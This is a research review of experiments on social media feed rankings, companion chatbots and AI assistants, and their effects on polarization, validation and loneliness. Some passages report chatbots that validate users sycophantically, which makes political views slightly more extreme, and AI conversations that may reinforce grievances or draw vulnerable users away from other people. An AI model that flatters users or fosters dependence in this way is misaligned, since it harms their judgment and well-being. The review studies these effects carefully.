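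The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the result. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological one had usually chosen it, perhaps because they like to control what they read. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but personality could still explain some of it.

The shift in opinion only partly fits what people worried about validation would predict. Opinions moved towards the content that X's algorithm was promoting at the time, instead of all users becoming surer of what they already believed. But the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so many of the people who moved were probably seeing things they were already inclined to accept.

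### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed X feeds without the company's help. In the summer before the 2024 US election, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week.

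Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible ranges for these effects run from almost nothing to nearly 5 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale while they scrolled, and seeing more had the opposite effect, by similar amounts. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in a survey after the experiment. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any change to their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

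Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and broader test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- One promoted posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity and compassion.
- Another did the same and also pushed down insults and moral outrage.
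- A third showed posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both parties.
- The last added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of dislike between the parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change undoes about two and a half years of growth. But if 100 people were ordered from least to most dislike, a reduction of 0.027 SD would move a person only from the middle to about 49th. The yearly growth therefore also seems small compared with the differences between people.

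The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), and adding news and contradicting stereotypes caused most of that decline. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and pushed down outrage reduced dislike by 0.042 SD without significantly reducing satisfaction.

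Six months of changed feeds in the study by Stray and colleagues had no larger effect than one week in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, so there is no sign here that such effects build up. But Stray and colleagues could change feeds only in desktop browsers, and participants could still scroll through their usual feeds on their phones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues had told participants to use X only in a browser. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have more influence than either experiment, because journalists, politicians and other people who post would have a reason to adapt their posts.

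### YouTube-style recommendations

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube, using real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the four experiments had 8,883 participants.

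One-sided suggestions changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced suggestions, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions on the issue mostly did not change significantly. In one of the experiments, conservatives moved 0.03 further to the right on a 0-to-1 scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned each person a fixed sequence of videos. Some sequences became steadily more extreme, but this had no substantial effect either.

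The videos themselves could persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. The one-sided suggestions probably had less effect because they changed only part of what people watched, and because people with balanced suggestions already tended to pick videos from their own side. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or on a few especially susceptible people.

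### Why feeds provoke as well as validate

An algorithm that favors posts that get reactions can rank an infuriating post above a pleasant one, as Twitter's did before the company became X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

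The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological posts did, and people felt worse about those opponents after reading it. The same readers were offered both sets of posts and did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, which is evidence that the algorithm was responding to reactions that people don't endorse on reflection. Its posts also made readers happier, so the algorithm seems to have favoured strong emotions in general.

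Posts often provoke and validate readers at the same time. A joke about the other party's stupidity may make a reader angry at that party and pleased to have their opinion of it confirmed. Feeds can therefore strengthen people's attachment to their own side even when much of what they show is unpleasant.

Outrage doesn't always hold attention better than other content. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. When Stray and colleagues changed the rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X could apparently have shown less divisive content and kept people slightly longer, at least on desktop computers.

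Milli and colleagues also considered a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that matched the user's views. A company could therefore make its feed less provocative but more validating. Chatbot ratings have a similar problem.

### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

Deactivation experiments test the whole product, including the feed, the comments and the time it takes up. The largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform before the 2020 election. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had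 felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of emotional state than people who left for one week, and the improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result missed the researchers' threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The average psychological treatment in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times as much.

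Effects may be larger in some groups than the averages suggest. The effect of leaving Facebook seemed to come mostly from people over 35, and the effect of leaving Instagram from young women. Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, Business Today (2026) reports. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need confirmation. The trial included no one under 18 and relied on people willing to leave for $25 a week.

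App-use records show that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from the difference between these platforms and what replaced them, and little, if at all, from more time away from the phone.

This is weak evidence that feeds take people away from friends and family. On average, people who left Instagram did not spend less time on their phones, so they gained no extra time to spend with others. People who left Facebook may have gained some, but app records can't show whether they spent it with others. Participants could also keep talking privately with friends on Messenger and WhatsApp. The index did not measure loneliness, so the result is not directly comparable with the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up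 AI assistants.

Surveys would have been a poor substitute for this trial. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. They also mention a study that found Facebook worsened students' mental health as it gradually spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so the harm cannot have come from an algorithm that ranks posts, but it might have come from students comparing themselves with one another.

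Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that changing the order of posts significantly affected well-being, whereas leaving the platform improved it. Both trials were smaller than the deactivation experiment, though, and the one on X could easily have missed an improvement of 0.04 SD.

Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay misses the invitations and news that still circulate there, whereas friends who quit together might move their conversations elsewhere. The effect of Facebook on a whole community could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.060 SD per person.

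### How feeds and chatbots compare as sources of validation

A feed shows people posts written for a general audience, while a chatbot writes an answer for one user. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister may relate to a post about selfish relatives, but a chatbot can tell them that their sister was wrong. If they post about the quarrel, friends can say the same in the comments, but the sister or someone who knows her may also see the post and object, which they can't do in a private chat.

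People can see some signs of selection in a feed, such as each post's author and usually a count of likes, and they may know that an account belongs to a campaigner. They can't see which posts the algorithm left out, and most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did not notice when their feeds changed. A chatbot's selection is even less visible because it presents supporting and opposing points in a single answer, with no separate authors to judge. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered validating chatbots unbiased.

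Chatbots may nevertheless offer more disagreement than feeds do. The median Facebook user saw over three times as much content from like-minded sources as from opposing ones. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave about 1.6 arguments for the user's inclination for every one against it. These figures measure different things, since the Facebook figure includes posts that contain no argument, such as a friend's holiday photos. But someone who asks a chatbot about a decision will probably read at least one reason against it, while someone scrolling through a feed may not.

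A few minutes with the validating chatbot of Rathje and colleagues made political attitudes slightly more extreme, whereas three months with fewer like-minded posts on Facebook had no measurable effect. These results do not show that private, tailored agreement changes minds more than agreeable posts do, because the chatbot experiment added validation and measured attitudes straight afterwards, while the Facebook experiment removed some validation and waited weeks. The chatbot was also instructed to validate people, and its effect was not significant without those instructions.

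The experiments support two separate conclusions. More validation from a chatbot can strengthen people's views, and changing how a feed ranks posts can slightly change what its users think and feel. The experiments don't establish that chatbots persuade people more because they are private or respond to personal details, or that feeds and chatbots reinforce each other, for example when someone reads an alarming claim on X and asks a chatbot to confirm it. A direct comparison would need to give similar people the same issue and the same amount of time with either a feed or a chatbot, then measure their certainty again some weeks later.

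## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it?

Companion chatbots make people feel less lonely for a short time, but there is little good evidence that the relief lasts. In two trials lasting two and three weeks, daily users ended up no less lonely than people who kept a journal or played word games. Some studies covering a year or more link turning to chatbots for company with later loneliness or lower well-being. But lonely people are also more likely to turn to chatbots, and no study has fully separated whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use.

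### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, a chatbot that the researchers had built on an early OpenAI model to act as a talkative companion. The table gives average loneliness on a 100-point scale:

| What people did | Participants | Before | After | Change |
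|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to Jessie, knowing it was a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, much the same as talking to a person. People felt better even when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. But the person was a stranger on a paid survey site, who may be a poor substitute for a friend. The groups were also small. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error on the difference between the chatbot and the person at about seven points either way, as large as the relief itself. The experiment shows that both kinds of conversation helped,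 but not that they helped equally.

In another experiment, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a newer version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. Loneliness fell by about 6 points during the average session, but most of that relief must have worn off by the next day. Otherwise, the drops over seven sessions would have totaled about 41 points, more than the average score before a session (37). Loneliness did decline gradually over the week, but it declined at a similar pace among 362 people who only answered the questionnaire each day.

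De Freitas and colleagues also tested what causes the relief. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. The journal version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds an experiment suggesting that distraction and the chance to talk about oneself do not explain the effect on their own.

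Warmth and attention therefore seem to matter more than having something to do. These experiments did not vary how often the chatbot agreed with people, so they can't show whether a companion has to be sycophantic to be comforting. A friend can make someone feel heard while disagreeing with them.

### Two or three weeks of daily use

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether daily relief from loneliness adds up over time. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many are away from home and have yet to make friends. Each day for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), one group texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote a one-sentence daily journal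 entry.

Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end of the fortnight, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although the chatbot did comfort students, who were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal.

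The human partners had some advantages. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to AI, notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend to have lunch with. A housebound person may have no fellow student to text, and the researchers accept that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

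Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to either talk to Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with questions about friendships, belonging and support. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found after a single session.

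Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. Their scores for social health were no higher, though, so users may overstate such benefits. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents in the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% in the word-game group. People who choose to download a companion app may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to try one.

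A study reported by PsyPost found a more favourable result. Participants who interacted with Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, although both groups started out equally lonely. The Replika users were also less socially anxious. This suggests that the benefits may not always disappear within days, but it is only one study, and neither of the trials lasting two or three weeks found the same benefit.

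### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions and chatting for company, so the results probably cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

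The researchers measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the past four months. The other was a broader measure of how socially connected they felt. The two measures agreed about what loneliness does to chatbot use, but not about the reverse:

| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Did people who used chatbots more feel lonelier four months later? |
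|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant change |

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the single question measures feelings that change from month to month, whereas the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself. After a bad spring, someone may say they felt more isolated than in winter but still believe they have close friends. A stable view of oneself can influence how often people turn to a chatbot, which would explain the "yes" in the first column. But four months of somewhat heavier use may be too little to change that view, even if it does affect their recent feelings.

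The apparent effect of chatbot use on loneliness could also be due to chance, since testing two measures makes a false positive more likely, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. A long spell of low mood could also have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, although the researchers accounted for some upheavals, such as breakups and house moves. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is firmer than the evidence for the reverse, because it appeared on both measures.

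### Companionship on Character.AI

The people in that study were ordinary adults, many of whom never used a chatbot socially. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

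Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their most-used chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated sessions, and romantic or intimate role play in 68%. Some of this was presumably storytelling rather than a wish for company, but asking people for their main purpose clearly misses a lot of companionship.

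People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they were more willing to tell them personal things. Those who named companionship also scored lower on well-being, a measure that combined loneliness with life satisfaction, mood, support and a sense of belonging. Among people who used chatbots equally intensely, companionship users scored 0.48 lower on the study's scale. Among people with equally large social networks, the gap was 0.22, and the plausible range almost reached zero. At least part of the larger gap may exist because companionship users have fewer friends.

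Zhang and colleagues report that the well-being gap between companionship users and other users was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely. In their model, the gap widened because well-being rose by about 0.30 for each SD of intensity among people with other purposes, while it stayed flat among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The intensity measure also covered attitudes such as pride in using chatbots, so a high score partly reflects liking them.

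Companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots had lower well-being, by about 0.30 for each standard deviation of disclosure. Among other users, those more willing to confide had slightly higher well-being. When people confided, they often wrote about emotional distress and sometimes about suicidal thoughts. Confiding may have made them feel worse, or they may have confided because they were already in distress. This pattern and the one for intensity were both unclear when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots instead of by their stated purpose for using them.

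Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use went with better outcomes among people with few friends than among people with many, as it should have if chatbots made up for missing friends. They did find that having many friends was less strongly linked to well-being among intense users than among light ones, which they take as a hint that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result also means that intense use was most strongly linked to higher well-being among people with few friends. It therefore fits the idea that chatbots partly make up for missing friends about as well as the idea that they weaken the benefits of friendship.

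Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, which a single survey cannot establish. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because it surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left. With only two surveys, it is also hard to tell whether people saw less of their friends before they felt worse or afterwards.

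### Replika users before and after

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. The team found Replika users by searching for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything these people had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

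The researchers needed to know how the same people's posts would have changed without Replika. They estimated this from three comparison groups: people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched users who had been similar beforehand in how often they posted, which words they used and how often they expressed distress. After matching, there were 1,984 Replika users and between about 5,700 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. The last step was to subtract one change from the other:

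Effect = change among Replika users − change among comparison users

If lonely posts rise from 1% to 1.8% of the total among Replika users, and from 1% to 1.2% among similar people, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points. This method removes any constant difference between the groups, such as one group's gloomier way of writing.

Lonely language increased by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, or about one extra post in every 200. Signs of suicidal thinking rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points more, and signs of depression by 1.3 to 1.8. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with others. The increases in distress are small in absolute terms, but they appeared in comparisons with all three groups. One of those groups was people who posted about ChatGPT, so a general interest in AI does not seem to explain the increases.

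They may still reflect what was happening in people's lives. Someone whose partner dies in March may download Replika in April and write sadly for months, and matching on the previous year's posts would not reveal this. Several people Yuan and colleagues interviewed had started using a companion during a lonely period or after a loss. The method also treats the first forum post as the start of use, although some people may have had the app for months by then.

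Some of the measured increase in lonely language could also come from people describing loneliness they already had. Joining a Replika forum gives them a new reason to write about it. One Replika user, for example, wrote that they had been losing friends and wondered whether the app could help. A post like that counts as lonely language. Someone who joins an Alexa forum is more likely to ask about a technical problem, such as lights that won't switch off.

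The 18 interviews help explain how a companion might draw someone away from others, though not how often this happens. One man rehearsed a difficult conversation with a friend by talking to a character who resembled her, and found that this helped him organize his thoughts. Another participant no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because "Replika is enough for me". The same person had tried to put human contact first but kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. The researchers recruited interviewees through online groups for companion users, and people who quickly lost interest in an app would be unlikely to join one.

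Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* quotes one of the researchers, who concludes that people eventually stop reaching out to others. The interviews contain examples of this, but the Reddit data can't confirm it because posts don't record how often someone meets a friend.

### Why comfort might not reduce loneliness

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users expressed a stronger need for company and support than word-game players after one week and after two, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had gone by the third week. If loneliness normally pushes people to look for company, a chatbot that eases it every evening could remove the reason to call a friend, but this trial, the best test of that idea so far, is evidence against it. Perhaps the conversations reminded people of what they were missing. The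 results give little sign that Replika satisfied their need for company.

A companion chatbot also makes no demands. It is never tired or busy, and it never needs help. Yuan and colleagues think that people who get used to this find human relationships more of an effort by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found this change in expectations among users of a sycophantic chatbot, but no drop in the time they spent with others, so the change does not necessarily lead to withdrawal.

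Lack of reciprocity may matter more. In the UBC trial, Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, yet students were more likely to respond with care when they were texting a person. Li suggests that people feel they matter partly because they can support others, and a chatbot has no troubles they can help with. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist quoted by Fortune (2026), similarly says that people do not come away from a chatbot feeling that another person knows them. De Freitas and colleagues' participants did feel heard, but feeling heard for 15 minutes is different from having someone who will ask next week how the job interview went. Li's explanation is plausible but untested, because the trial did not vary whether students could give support.

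The main alternative to all these accounts is that companions do no harm and simply attract lonely people. Suppose future users of an app score 50 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 35. If the app lowers its users' scores by five points, a later survey will still find them ten points lonelier than non-users, and the app will look harmful although it helped. This kind of selection certainly occurs, as the studies by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang and colleagues indicate. It could explain the whole gap in the single Character.AI survey, but it is a less complete explanation for the results of studies that followed the same people over time.

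### Who benefits and who does worse

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social network size and signs of problematic use predicted it better. The researchers sorted participants into seven types, including people who had gained social confidence and people at risk of withdrawing further. Because the survey recorded users at a single point in time, it can't show that the chatbot caused the confidence or the withdrawal.

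Chatbots most clearly benefit people's social lives when used to prepare for human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This suggests that a chatbot can help people who have someone to talk to but are nervous about starting.

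People who confide their worst troubles mainly to a companion chatbot have the most worrying results, but nobody knows how they would have fared without one. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the social effects reported by 31 psychologically vulnerable participants and those reported by 47 others. The groups were small, and a trial that pays people to use Replika for ten minutes a day is weak evidence about someone who talks to it half the night. Dunn says it is still unclear whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. She compares them to potato chips, which are worth eating if there is nothing else but should not replace proper meals.

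### How much the length of the studies explains

The studies are easier to reconcile when their lengths are side by side:

| Study | Time span | Random assignment | Result for people using chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Yes | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One week | Yes | Less lonely after each session, with no sign that the relief built up |
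| UBC | Two weeks | Yes | No less lonely than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Yes | No less lonely than with word games |
| Folk and Dunn | One year | No | Lonelier on one of two measures |
| Yuan and colleagues | One year before and one after | No | More lonely and distressed language |

Timescale explains the difference between the top and the middle of the table quite well. In the week-long experiment, people felt relief after every session but it accumulated little, so someone can feel better after a session and still be just as lonely a fortnight later. The wording of the questionnaires also contributes to the difference, because a question about how people feel right now will pick up a passing lift in mood that a question about their life in general may miss.

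It is much less certain that longer use turns a neutral effect into a harmful one. Every study in the table that lasted three weeks or less assigned people at random, and the longer ones did not, so their results could differ because of the length of use or because of the weaker method. The participants also differed, since researchers had asked people in the shorter studies to use a chatbot, while people in the longer ones had chosen to use one. Folk and Dunn's study is the best evidence that harm develops later, because it followed the same people for a year, but its two measures of loneliness disagreed about whether it does.

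## Does everyday use of an AI assistant reduce human contact?

Everyday use of an AI assistant may slightly reduce human contact, but the best evidence is a single experiment. ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks reported seeing more people and feeling a little less lonely, although most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks. Other research has found that people who choose to spend more time with a chatbot socialise less, but it can't show that the chatbot is the reason.

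### Four weeks with ChatGPT

An early trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared different ways of using ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to communicate by text, through a voice with a professional manner or through a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to talk about any topic they chose, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). This made nine groups, and 981 people finished the study.

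In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned modes and topics had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In the first version, from March 2025, they had reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison can mislead because the voice affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore keener to use the chatbot than someone who talked for ten minutes, so matching them on time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

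The trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because everyone used it. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and with slightly less social contact, but holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Most participants also used ChatGPT little more than the researchers asked them to. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day overall. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, about a fifth of what Apptopia reports for the heaviest tenth of ChatGPT's users.

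### Why the link with heavier use does not show cause

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and with less social contact, whichever group they were in. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the five-minute minimum, so heavier and lighter users may have differed from the start.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion report led by OpenAI, found that people who had less social contact at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and how sociable people were at the start, which accounts for this difference but not for changes during the month. If a flatmate moved out,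 for example, someone could have less company and more time to use ChatGPT.

The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was also modest, at −0.22, so differences in use were associated with about 5% of the variation in that change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, and those who dropped out may have responded differently.

People's choices about how to use a chatbot can look like effects of the chatbot. In ordinary use, Phang and colleagues found that most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when their trial assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations contained more of these signs overall. The difference in ordinary use probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, heavier users could have been lonelier because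 lonely people choose to use the chatbot more, but the trial didn't test this by assigning different amounts of time.

### Emotional use is concentrated in a small group

Phang and colleagues also examined more than three million real ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 and early 2025. Language models labelled each conversation for behaviour such as seeking support or expressing affection, so no employee had to read it. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on at least one day.

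Emotional use was rare even among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of these users showed the sign in under 1% of their conversations or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Only a minority of power users showed more of these signs over time.

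In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than randomly sampled users to consider ChatGPT a friend or to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of each group held these views. Respondents volunteered for the survey, and neither the survey nor the conversation logs recorded how often they met friends.

If emotional use is concentrated in so few users, studies of average users will largely miss its effects. Any effect of assistants on most users' social lives would then probably come from practical use, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe when they might have called their mother.

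### When people start daily personal conversations

A much larger experiment in France did compare more chatbot use with ordinary life. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned participants either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the number of participants as 12,365.

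The people who talked to AI every day became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that these conversations may sometimes reinforce a person's grievances or prolong their rumination, leaving them less inclined to go out or call a friend.

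This is stronger evidence of cause than the link with heavier use in the MIT trial, because people were randomly assigned to have the conversations. But the comparison group had no daily task. Writing about personal problems in a diary every day for a month might also make people gloomier, and the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about problems from the effect of AI. The effects may also be small. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.06 SD with 8,000 people completing both surveys. The companion trials described earlier were far too small to detect a difference of that size, so their null results don't contradict this one.

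### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of practical AI use by taking AI away from people who already relied on it. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao says that many earlier experiments had studied people just starting to use AI, and that her team wanted to know what sustained use does.

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Of these, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and 1,250 met all the requirements. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month, use it as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, and have Chrome as their main browser. Of the 625 people in the final sample, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and about a fifth had never used AI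 for social purposes.

Between May and July 2026, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Participants completed a survey about their loneliness, well-being, social life and work.
2. Chance assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day.
3. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI websites during the break. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone.
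4. Everyone answered four more surveys over the following two weeks, as well as short daily questionnaires on their mood, work and social contact.
5. Two weeks later, Zhao and colleagues surveyed them again.

Participants could earn $22.25 for the surveys, plus $80 for completing the two-week break or $5.71 for the one-day break. Among those who finished the main part of the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. The extension could have missed use of a rival assistant's phone app, so detecting such use depended on participants admitting it.

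The table shows how the two-week group's changes differed from the one-day group's:

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Feeling of having social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
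| Time spent socialising, from daily questionnaires | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
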